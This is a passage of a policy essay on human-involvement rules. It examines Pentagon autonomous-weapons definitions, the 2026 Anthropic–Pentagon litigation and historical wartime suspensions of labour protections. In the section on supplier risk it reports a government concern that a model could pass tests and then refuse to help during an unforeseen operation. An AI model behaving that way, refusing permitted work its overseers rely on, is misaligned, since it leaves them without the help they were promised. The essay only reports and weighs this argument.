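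Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the critical gap is the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and calls for updating the definitions. This matters because the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find possible targets, rank them and decide when to fire, as long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select them. The definition doesn't specify how long the operator must look or what the operator must know before agreeing.

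Suppose a manufacturer adds a screen to the valley drone. The drone finds a tank, draws a box around it and waits for an operator to press a button. The operator has three seconds to judge a blurred image and approves nearly every target, much like the border officer who clicks "confirm" four hundred times an hour. The manufacturer could argue that the drone is now semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even though its software still makes almost every choice.

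An updated definition could require operators to have enough time and information to reject a target, as British data-protection guidance already requires for people who review automated decisions. More weapons would then need the review. If the review became stricter but the definition stayed the same, this drone would still be exempt, and other manufacturers would have a reason to add the same button.

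## Can an AI supplier require human involvement when the state refuses it?

An AI company can write a stricter rule than the Pentagon's into its contract. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had such a rule for about two years. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the agencies' terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

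Only the weapons limit is a human-involvement rule, since the surveillance limit would apply even if a person approved every search. The weapons limit was stricter than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which could allow a drone to choose which tanks to attack in the valley. Anthropic's terms would probably have prohibited the army from using Claude to make that choice. The AI Act excludes military uses (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), so a European company in the same position would also depend on its contract.

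### How the dispute began

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also worried that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

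The word "lawful" would have given Anthropic little assurance about weapons. Congress has not written the Pentagon's human-judgment standard into law, so a supplier that accepts the clause relies on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the two sides were arguing mainly about who would decide how Claude could be used if that intention changed.

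On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Rita Lin, the judge in California, later noted that invoking the Act implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while the supply-chain designation treated it as a danger.

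Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

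Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to pause the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

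### Two rulings under two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the Washington court ruled against it two to one on 25 September. The second ruling did not overturn the first, because Congress gave the Washington court exclusive review of designations under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the older law.

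| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
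| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Could it give notice afterwards? | No | Yes, because of the need to move quickly |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin also blocked Trump's order to federal agencies and struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, a ban the government had stopped defending. The Washington ruling still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and systems that contractors supply to it.

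### Is a supplier that can change the model a security risk?

In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped this claim. In the California case, nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what soldiers ask it.

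The government's better argument was that Anthropic could disable the system through a new version, without touching the deployed copy. Suppose the Pentagon uses Claude to help plan air defence, and Anthropic trains next year's version to be more cautious about weapons. The new version could pass the Pentagon's tests, then refuse to help during an attack the testers hadn't imagined. Keeping the old version would avoid this, but the Washington majority thought the Pentagon could not rely on AI "trapped in amber". The majority also took seriously what it called the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

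Testing may not remove this risk. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware. But this is true of every company's models, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Only the government's lack of trust in Anthropic set the company apart.

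Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon, but the government also pointed to two episodes. In one, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and nobody showed that Anthropic had tried to stop it. The other was a December 2025 meeting at which, according to Michael, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits.

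If Michael's account is right, this is a serious objection. An officer would have needed Anthropic's permission for any use its terms prohibited, and during an attack might have had to wait for someone to answer the phone. Anthropic could reply that it was offering a way to get an exception, which is more flexible than a prohibition alone. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the limits in its usage policy.

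The government's lawyer in Washington also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company that has refused one use may be more likely to refuse another. But Anthropic had refused openly, and the Pentagon feared secret changes. If the Pentagon blacklists suppliers for stating their limits, others will have a reason to hide their objections, and it will know less about which models might fail.

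### Did the Pentagon punish speech?

Anthropic argued that the government had violated its First Amendment right to free speech by retaliating against it for criticising military uses of AI. Much of its evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in a memorandum that the company's risk level rose as it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The announcement also came a day after Amodei's public refusal, before officials had completed the required findings.

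The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its contracts, and that the penalties came only after it rejected the clause. The Washington majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but held that the refusal, rather than the advocacy, had caused the exclusion.

The judges in effect disagreed about what would have happened if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that the limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and that Michael was still negotiating after the designation. On her reading, the Pentagon would have made a deal once it had punished the company in public. There is strong evidence of anger at Anthropic's statements, but it is weaker evidence that the Pentagon would have tolerated a silent refusal, because Hegseth had already ordered in January that every AI contract include an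 "any lawful use" clause.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington on grounds that did not depend on motive. In her view, the 2018 law covers deceptive acts such as sabotage, and Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

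On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

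Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would not restore the limit on autonomous weapons. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her March order did not require it to use Claude. The courts can stop the government from punishing a supplier for its terms, but they have not required the government to accept those terms.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

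While both cases were pending, Trump signed NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also ordered an update of the Pentagon's weapons directive. According to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026), it bars suppliers from disabling deployed models without approval, so they cannot exercise one form of human oversight, stopping the system, on their own.

The ban has a reasonable purpose. Soldiers who depend on a system in combat need to know that a company won't turn it off over a contract dispute. But the ban weakens any human-involvement rule in the contract. If a supplier learned that an army was letting its model choose human targets in breach of their agreement, it would have to get approval or go to court before cutting off the service.

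The ban changes little for Claude on the Pentagon's own systems, since Anthropic had no means of disabling the model there. It would matter more to a company that runs its model on its own servers. Such a company could still decline another contract, but it could no longer refuse at the moment of the order, as a soldier can.

### Buying from someone else

Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic by 10 September, and he expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Constantin reports that work on Maven, a system supplied by the defence contractor Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael said the Pentagon had to be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way".

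The 90 per cent is the Pentagon's own figure, and it doesn't show whether the replacements work as well. But it suggests that one supplier's refusal delayed the Pentagon by months at most. Hegseth had predicted this in February, when he told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised its concerns.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. His description is weak evidence of what the deal contained, because his company, Anthropic, had just lost business to OpenAI. A technical safeguard might block some uses of a model in weapons, but it would not by itself require an officer to approve a strike. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief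 supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

This fits the competition hypothesis, at least for suppliers. Anthropic kept its rule and lost the work to companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms or negotiated their own. Reuters reported that Anthropic also says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In the payoff example, a regulator could protect a rule by fining every firm that dropped it, but here the state penalised the firm that kept it.

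The episode is weaker evidence about rivalry between states. If the Pentagon really had no plans to use Claude in autonomous weapons, the limit did not yet put it at a disadvantage against a foreign enemy. Mass surveillance of Americans would not obviously help it against one either. Officials may have feared needing these uses later, but they also disliked having a company tell them what to do, and Lin found that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who urged the full court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, supporters argued in part that Anthropic's position strengthens the government's global edge in AI.

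A supplier with a large enough technical lead might be better able to insist on human involvement. Officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it, and in April they discussed working together on Mythos, its new model. If no other company could have offered anything close to Claude, the Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's limits, do without Claude, or try to force the company to supply it. The effect would have been similar if all the leading companies had insisted on the same limits, but each could have won a large contract by dropping them.

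### Should companies set these limits at all?

Hegseth objected mainly on democratic grounds, writing that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Many people may find the company's limits sensible, but another supplier could use the same power to obstruct a war it opposed, or to demand looser rules for a customer it liked. Amodei accepted part of this argument, saying in his public refusal that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

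However, a supplier that declines to sell for a particular use cannot block that use as long as the government can buy elsewhere. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company. The democratic argument is a good reason for the government to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. It is a much weaker reason to label the company a security risk or bar contractors from dealing with it, because neither step was necessary to keep military decisions under public control.

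A law from Congress requiring human judgment would have a stronger democratic basis than the Pentagon's own directive or a company's terms. It would also apply to every model the Pentagon bought, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

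## How have governments suspended labour protections in wartime?

Governments were suspending labour protections in wartime long before AI existed. These protections included working-hour limits and staffing rules, which specify who must do a job or how many people must do it.

Suppose a law requires two drivers in every locomotive and limits each to eight hours of work a day. Suspending the hours limit makes both drivers work longer, while suspending the two-driver rule removes one of them. A rule that an officer must examine every watchlist match resembles the two-driver rule, because suspending it takes a person out of the task. Suspensions of hours limits increase human work, so they are weak evidence about whether states will replace people with machines, but they do show how governments write emergency powers and what they lose by using them.

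### The American eight-hour laws

By 1917, federal law limited labourers and mechanics on American public works to eight hours a day. A navy spending act of 4 March 1917 let the president suspend the limit for work under government contracts "in case of national emergency". During a suspension, employers had to pay at least time and a half for every hour beyond eight.

An emergency outside combat could justify suspending the eight-hour limit. On 3 April, three days before Congress declared war on Germany, President Woodrow Wilson's *Executive Order 2572* (1917) suspended the limit for thirty days so that the Department of Agriculture's contractors could distribute seed faster. On 28 April, Wilson's *Executive Order 2605* (1917) suspended it for the War Department's military buildings and for any other public work that the Secretary of War judged important for national defence. The order also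 declared the war an "extraordinary emergency". An older eight-hour law made an exception for such emergencies, so people who worked directly for the government could now work longer days too.

President Franklin Roosevelt began suspending the limit about a year before the United States entered the Second World War. In *The Impact of the War upon Labor Law*, a 1942 survey, the Labor Department lawyer Ziskind cites thirteen orders between December 1940 and January 1942, and says presidents used the power at this stage mainly to build naval bases on islands. *Executive Order 8797* of June 1941, archived by the American Presidency Project, covered army construction in Puerto Rico, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone.

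Later orders covered work further from the front. In October 1942, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9251* covered airfields and let the head of the Civil Aeronautics Administration choose the projects. That December, *Executive Order 9290* (Roosevelt, 1942) covered the War Department's public works inside the United States, and *Executive Order 9441* (Roosevelt, 1944) later added the maintenance of veterans' hospitals.

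| Date of order | Work covered | Stated reason | Pay beyond eight hours | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 1917 | Contracts for distributing seed | "Present emergency conditions" | Time and a half | Thirty days |
| 28 April 1917 | Military buildings and defence works | The war | Time and a half | The emergency, or until further orders |
| 3 October 1942 | Airfields and air-navigation works | Shortage of skilled workers | Time and a half | The emergencies declared in 1939 and 1941 |
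| 28 December 1942 | War Department works at home | Shortage of workers | Time and a half | The same |
| 11 May 1944 | Veterans' Administration works | Shortage of workers | Whatever existing law required | The same |

The three later orders in the table were based on a shortage of workers. A government short of workers wants more human labour, whereas one that drops a human check on a machine usually wants less. The orders had no fixed end date, and the War Department's suspension outlasted the fighting. After the war, Truman's *Executive Order 9898* replaced the December 1942 order but still allowed longer days at time and a half, for purposes that included "the fulfillment of international commitments".

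### How a ban became a price

A mechanic who earned $4 for an eight-hour day made 50 cents an hour. If he worked ten hours under one of these orders, he earned 75 cents for each of the last two, for a total of $5.50. At his ordinary rate he would have earned $5.

The order let the contractor employ the mechanic for those two hours, which had been illegal at any wage, if it paid him an extra 50 cents. Hiring another available mechanic at the ordinary rate was cheaper, so the surcharge gave the contractor a reason to take on more people before overworking the ones it had. If no one else was available, it could pay the surcharge and finish the building. In September 1940 Congress passed a statute on the same terms, allowing workdays longer than eight hours if the extra hours were paid at time and a half or more.

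A human-involvement rule could let a border agency in a hurry skip the officer's check, but charge it for every match that took effect without one. The agency would then have a reason to bring the officers back once it could find them. The exemptions in the AI Act and in British data-protection law contain no such charge, so an agency that uses them saves the officer's wages as well as the time.

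According to Ziskind, the campaign against the overtime surcharge peaked in February 1942, when one bill proposed to repeal the overtime provisions of seventeen laws. A similar bill failed decisively after hearings before the House Committee on Naval Affairs, where officials from the war agencies testified that it was unnecessary. Most war plants were already running an average of 48 hours a week, and the production schedule did not depend on abolishing overtime pay. Union contracts generally required the extra pay anyway.

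Congress also left three major wage laws in force. The Davis-Bacon Act set minimum wages on federal construction, the Walsh-Healey Act did so for companies that supplied the government, and the Fair Labor Standards Act set a general minimum and required overtime pay. The first two nearly lapsed by accident because they took effect through the specifications issued with invitations for competitive bids, and early defence bills dropped competitive bidding to save time. Congress noticed and amended most of the bills to preserve both laws, but two acts of 1940, on defence spending and defence housing, failed to preserve Walsh-Healey.

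That near miss matters for weapons because a protection that depends on a step in procurement can disappear when somebody speeds up procurement, even if nobody argued against the protection. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons is one such step.

There were also smaller exemptions. For example, the Labor Department exempted contracts for certain canned fruits and vegetables from the Walsh-Healey Act at the request of the war agencies. When Roosevelt complained that double pay on Sundays and holidays discouraged factories from running all week, both big union federations voluntarily agreed to give it up unless the day was a worker's seventh in a row.

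Some American states waived their own limits on working hours one employer at a time. From 1941 New York's Industrial Commissioner let individual manufacturers exceed limits on hours, night shifts and seven-day weeks for six months, according to the New York State Archives' *War Emergency Dispensation Committee*. The legislature did not approve the procedure until January 1942, when it also validated all the commissioner's earlier decisions. In 1943 it extended the scheme to essential civilian industries.

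The need to suspend labour protections in wartime could appear weak. On 6 November 1918, five days before the armistice, a War Department office forwarded a certificate of emergency asking Tennessee's chief factory inspector to suspend the weekly day of rest at one laundry in Chattanooga. FRASER (1918), the digital archive of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, holds the letter.

### The war clause in international labour law

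The first convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention* (1919), made the eight-hour day an international standard, but Article 14 allows a government to suspend the rules "in the event of war or other emergency endangering the national safety". The ILO's *C30 Hours of Work Commerce and Offices Convention 1930* (1930) repeats the clause almost word for word for shops and offices.

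The 1919 convention sets much stricter conditions for overtime under ordinary pressure of work than for suspension in wartime. A government that wants to allow overtime for a busy season must consult employers' and workers' organisations where they exist, fix a maximum number of extra hours, require at least one and a quarter times the usual pay, and send the ILO full information about the regulations. Article 14, which covers wartime suspension, has none of these conditions, no time limit and no test of necessity. Because it applies to all "the provisions of this Convention", a government at war could suspend the overtime premium along with the limit on hours.

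The ILO treaty requires more justification for an exception when a cannery has surplus peaches than for a suspension when a state declares an emergency. Article 23 of the GDPR is far stricter than the ILO's emergency clause because it requires a restriction to be necessary and proportionate. Wilson and Roosevelt kept the overtime premium because American statutes and politics required it. A government bound only by the ILO's clause could have dropped it.

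### Britain's bargain with the unions in 1915

British engineering unions had rules and workshop customs that reserved certain jobs for skilled men. By early 1915, these were hindering shell production. Many skilled men had joined the army, and the government wanted factories to use semi-skilled men and women instead, a policy known as dilution.

The British government first negotiated with the unions. In talks at the Treasury from 17 to 19 March 1915, union representatives agreed to suspend rules and customs that restricted output or limited the employment of semi-skilled or female workers. In return, the government promised to make every contractor on war work commit to restoring the old rules afterwards, according to the agreement reprinted in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917). A week later, The Spectator (1915) listed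 the other main terms, including a ban on stoppages in munitions work, arbitration of disputes, and protection of pay rates when less skilled workers came in.

The unions gave only partial consent. According to the TUC, the British federation of trade unions, the miners walked out on the first day, and the representatives had no power to commit the whole movement. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, whose members had the most to lose, signed only after the government separately assured it that the suspension would apply only in firms doing war work and that those firms' excess profits would be limited.

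Parliament turned the bargain into law that summer in the Munitions of War Act. The Act let the Minister of Munitions declare a factory a "controlled establishment", where restrictive customs lapsed and strikes were illegal. Strikers could be fined up to £5 a day, and employers up to £5 a day for each worker they locked out. An amending act of January 1916 let the minister extend the same control to the government's own factories.

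Hansard's *Schedule II* (1915), the record of the Commons debate on 1 July, gives the conditions that controlled factories had to accept:

- Any departure from pre-war practice was to last only for the war, and could not prejudice the unions' position when they sought to resume the old rules.
- Semi-skilled men who took over skilled work received the usual district rate for it, and bringing in women could not lower the customary rate for a job.
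- The factory had to keep a record of each change, open to government inspection.
- Workers were to have notice of changes where practicable, and a chance to discuss them locally if they wanted one.
- After the war, men returning from the forces and men who had worked there before the factory came under control had priority for jobs.

Few modern waivers are this careful. The record is especially practical because people can't restore a workshop custom they have forgotten.

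MPs saw at once that enforcement was the weak point. Fred Jowett, a Labour member, complained that there was "no security whatever" that the old rules would come back. His amendment would have let an arbitration tribunal order their return and fine a defiant employer £100 a day. Jowett withdrew it after Arthur Henderson, answering for the government, said that the Act's procedures for settling disputes would stay in place for twelve months after the war and could be used for this purpose. Jowett also asked that the ministry draw up the factories' records in consultation with both sides, because he feared that employers would not keep them properly. Henderson refused because the unions themselves had asked the government to put the March terms into the bill unchanged.

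Women's pay was another gap. Henderson explained that a woman doing a man's job would get the same piece rate, or pay per finished item. But W. C. Anderson, another Labour MP, pointed out that this gave her no equality if the factory paid her by the hour.

### Is dilution like automation?

The main difference between dilution and dropping a human-involvement rule is that dilution replaced some people with other people. But it also depended on employers mechanising more of the work and splitting skilled jobs into simpler steps that newcomers could learn quickly.

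Suppose a skilled turner used to make a fuse from start to finish. The factory now divides the job between five machines, each run by a woman with a few weeks' training, and the turner sets up the machines and deals with faults. His change from doing every step to supervising several at once is roughly the move from in the loop to on the loop. But each machine still has a person at it, so even this is a milder change than letting software turn travellers away by itself.

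The British case gives the competition hypothesis some support. Largely as the hypothesis predicts, a state in a dangerous war suspended rules about who had to do a job in the industry where delay helped the enemy most, and assurances given to the engineers kept the suspension out of other firms. The hypothesis doesn't predict how much the government conceded in return. The government guaranteed pay rates, limited profits and promised to restore the rules because the unions could have made it very hard to keep the factories running.

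When a government wants to drop a border officer's check because the barrier works without her, she has less to bargain with than a skilled turner had in wartime Britain. The traveller whom the check protects has even less. A turner could see a newcomer at his lathe and complain to his union, but a traveller may never learn that no officer looked at the match. If Britain's bargain held because the workers who lost the rule's protection were also indispensable, it is a poor guide to how governments will treat people whom machines can replace.

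A government committee on munition workers' health wanted factories to give people a weekly day of rest, but concluded that "competition and other causes" often made it difficult for one employer to act without the others. It suggested imposing restrictions on all controlled establishments together. The employers faced the same problem as the hockey players with helmets, and the government could impose this remedy because it had authority over every factory.

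### Longer trains and smaller crews

A 1912 Arizona law limited passenger trains to fourteen cars and freight trains to seventy. It was formally a safety rule, but it worked partly as a staffing rule, because shorter trains meant more trains and each needed a crew. A load of 140 freight cars had to cross the state as two trains with two crews, although one crew could have taken it without the law.

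The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, suspended state laws limiting train length from 15 September 1942 for the rest of the war. It listed "to save manpower" first among its reasons, ahead of saving locomotives and relieving congested terminals. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), which describes the order, reports that Arizona's law had made one railway run 4,304 extra freight trains in the state in 1938, 30 per cent more than it would otherwise have needed. Compliance cost the state's two main railways about $1 million a year.

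This is the nearest American parallel to suspending a human-involvement rule, since railroads could now move the same freight with fewer people. It also shows that a government can lift a rule faster than an industry can adapt. Southern Pacific could not take full advantage of the order during the war because it had built its Arizona lines for short trains. Some of its sidings were too short for long trains, and none of its engines in service there could pull them.

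Dropping the rule added little private risk and may have reduced it. Long trains jolt more when the slack between their cars closes up, which sometimes injured crew members. But the trial court found that running more, shorter trains caused more collisions, including with cars at level crossings, and that the law made railways more dangerous overall. In June 1945 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Arizona could not apply the law to interstate trains because it burdened commerce between states. The case concerned trains run in 1940, before the wartime order.

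Full-crew laws fixed how many people had to work on a train. The commission's order dealt with the length of trains and did not lift the full-crew laws. The Court thought that these laws placed only a minimal burden on commerce, since a railway could pick up the extra crew at the state line and drop them off at the other side of the state. New York still had full-crew laws when ten railways sued to overturn them in 1961, according to the New York Court of Appeals (1968).

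The law may have protected the crews simply because nobody had given the regulator the power to remove them. The commission's emergency power covered "car service", meaning the use and movement of locomotives and cars, and it is not obvious that this included the number of people on board. A supporter of the competition hypothesis could still point out that the costly rule was suspended and the cheap one stayed.

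### Waivers for ships

Soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor, US President Franklin Roosevelt authorised officials to waive navigation and ship-inspection laws for the war effort. *Emergency US Maritime Authorities Potentially Available During the Crisis*, a guide by the law firm Winston & Strawn, reports that officials used these powers in the Second World War and the Korean War to relax requirements on the size and make-up of crews and on sailors' credentials. This allowed ships to sail with fewer or less qualified people than the law normally required.

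The US Coast Guard can still waive navigation and vessel inspection rules for national defence, even without a declared national emergency. The current procedure, set out in eCFR's *Waivers of Navigation and Vessel Inspection Laws and Regulations*, dates largely from 1951. Anyone with an interest in a ship, including its owner or master, can apply by naming the rules to be waived and certifying that national defence requires it. A Coast Guard officer at the port may grant the waiver if the urgency "outweighs the marine hazard involved". The officer refers the case to headquarters only if this won't delay the ship or otherwise harm national defence. In extreme urgency, the applicant can apply orally and send the paperwork later.

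If a freighter carrying ammunition must have three licensed engineers but has only two, the port officer must consider what could go wrong with two before waiving the rule. The written order must name the ship, the rule, the extent of the waiver and the period it covers. The Pentagon's directive requires neither step when the Deputy Secretary waives the review of an autonomous weapon. But the port officer is fairly junior to be deciding alone while a loaded ship waits at the quay, and would need courage to refuse.

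According to the statute's text on govinfo, Congress also requires a written explanation of why national defence needs certain waivers, including confirmation that there are too few qualified vessels. This requirement is useful, and a comparable rule for AI would make an agency show that it had too few qualified human reviewers before it stopped using them.

### Ukraine's martial-law statute

Ukraine's parliament passed Law 2136-IX, on labour relations under martial law, in March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. The law let employers extend the normal working week to as much as 60 hours and cut the weekly rest period to 24 hours. An amendment that July limited the 60-hour week to workers in critical infrastructure. The purpose was similar to that of the American orders of 1917 and 1942, which was to get more work from the existing workforce.

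The law also let employers dismiss people who were on sick leave or holiday, which peacetime law forbade. It still barred them from dismissing anyone on maternity leave. If the fighting made it impossible for a firm to provide work and for an employee to do it, the contract could be suspended. The employee remained formally employed but received no wages, and the law made Russia liable for the lost pay.

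The law made dismissal easier, which could help a firm that wanted to automate, but it did not lift requirements about who must do a particular job. A bombed factory that suspends its workers' contracts has lost the work itself rather than given it to a machine. Parliament tied the statute to martial law, so everything except the provision on compensation from Russia lapses when martial law ends. A law limited in this way can still last for years if the emergency does.

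### When do soldiers have a right to rest?

In July 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether the Working Time Directive, which limits working hours and guarantees rest, protects soldiers. A former sergeant brought the case, *B.K. v Slovenia*, after spending seven days in a row each month on guard duty at his barracks. The army paid him a normal wage for eight hours of each day and a smaller allowance for the remaining hours.

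The Court accepted that states organise their own armed forces, but held that the directive can still cover soldiers, depending on what they are doing. The directive doesn't apply to initial training, operational training or actual military operations. Nor does it apply to work so specialised that soldiers cannot take turns at it, to exceptional events in which following the rules would endanger the public, or to cases where a rota would inevitably harm real operations. Routine guard duty in peacetime could fall outside these exceptions, in which case the limits on hours would apply, although the army could still pay less for hours spent only on call.

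The Court's method in *B.K.* can be applied to human-involvement rules, although the case is about working hours and doesn't show that an army must keep a person in any given task. The AI Act exempts everything an army does with AI for military purposes, from choosing targets under fire to searching a database of faces at the gate of a quiet barracks. Under a test like the Court's, the army would have to explain why an officer could not check the match at the gate.

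## Did those suspensions raise output, and did the protections return?

The British government suspended its limits on hours in munitions plants when war broke out in 1914. Men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week, and a few worked more than 100. Many people doubted that this was wise, and in September 1915 the Ministry of Munitions set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise it on fatigue and hours. The committee's investigators produced some of the best evidence on whether suspending a labour protection raises weapons output.

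### Output at 56 hours and at 70

H. M. Vernon, a physiologist, followed four groups of workers at a large factory in the Midlands, mostly during 1916. About 100 women turned fuse bodies, 40 women milled screw threads, 56 men sized fuse bodies and 15 youths bored caps. Munitions factories mostly paid by the piece, so their wage records showed how much workers had produced. The workers didn't know that anyone was studying them.

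Almost a century later, the economist John Pencavel reanalysed these records in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014). He used 122 weekly observations, each giving a group's average output and the hours it actually worked, which ranged from 24 to 72.5. He fitted one curve to weeks under 49 hours and another to longer weeks, choosing 49 as the meeting point because it fitted the data best. Below 49 hours, output rose roughly in proportion to hours. Above 49, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers made roughly as much in 56 hours as in 70.

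For the same number of weekly hours, working on Sunday reduced output by about 10 per cent. On Pencavel's estimates, a woman who made 1,000 fuse bodies in a seven-day week of 70 hours would have made about 1,014 in a six-day week of 48.

The exact peak is uncertain, because few of the weeks were longer than 63 hours and other curves peak at 64 or 67. Pencavel concludes more cautiously that output barely responded to extra hours above 60. The records also leave out people who were off sick, so they may understate the harm from long weeks. In a second dataset, on 43 women who cut shell forgings to length, output rose in proportion to hours throughout, but most of them worked less than 49 hours.

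A limit of about 60 hours a week would therefore have reduced Britain's output very little. A 48-hour limit would have meant fewer shells, since output was still rising between 49 and 60 hours. The American eight-hour day meant a 48-hour, six-day week, so the presidents who suspended it may have gained some output, if building workers tired at the same rate as munition workers. But their contractors would have paid time and a half for overtime hours that produced less than ordinary ones.

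In January 1916 the committee recommended a maximum of 65 to 67 hours a week for men and 60 for women, girls and boys. The Home Office put these limits into a general order in September, during the Battle of the Somme. In its final report, in April 1918, the committee wanted still shorter hours. It knew of no employer who had tried a shorter week and wanted the longer one back. But before the Somme offensive, a union newspaper had complained that the ministry had let two munitions factories replace eight-hour shifts with twelve-hour ones.

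Britain thus restored part of the protection midway through the war that had prompted its suspension. This is compatible with the competition hypothesis, because a state gives its enemy no advantage by keeping a rule that doesn't reduce output. But the government needed two years and a team of investigators to find out that the longest hours didn't raise output.

### Did relaxing the staffing rules help?

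We can't tell from the studies of hours whether relaxing the rules on who could do a job raised output. Putting a newcomer on an idle lathe adds a fresh worker, rather than tiring an existing turner with another fourteen hours of work.

By the end of the war, women made up 77.6 per cent of employees in Britain's ammunition and explosives industry. Some did work that unions had reserved for skilled men, many of whom were in the army. Dilution very likely raised total output, because some machines would probably have stood idle if the unions had kept those rules.

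Its effect on output per worker is less clear. In fuse-turning, the investigators found no appreciable difference between experienced workers and recent arrivals, which suggests newcomers learned the job quickly. But they didn't compare either group with fully skilled turners. Factories were also changing their machines. The women who cut shell forgings made about 18 per cent more per hour after their factory installed easier-to-use clamps and automatic cutting tools, an increase unrelated to staffing rules.

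Sir Robert Horne, the Minister of Labour, told MPs in 1919 that Britain could not have won the war without the increased output. According to Hansard's *Restoration of Pre-War Practices (No. 3)*, he was asking them to restore the rules the unions had given up, so he had a reason to praise the result. The extra trains required by Arizona's limit on train length are a more direct measure of the burden a staffing rule can impose.

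Staffing rules were therefore probably more expensive to keep than a 60-hour limit on the working week, so their return is a better test of the competition hypothesis.

### Britain restores the rules in 1919

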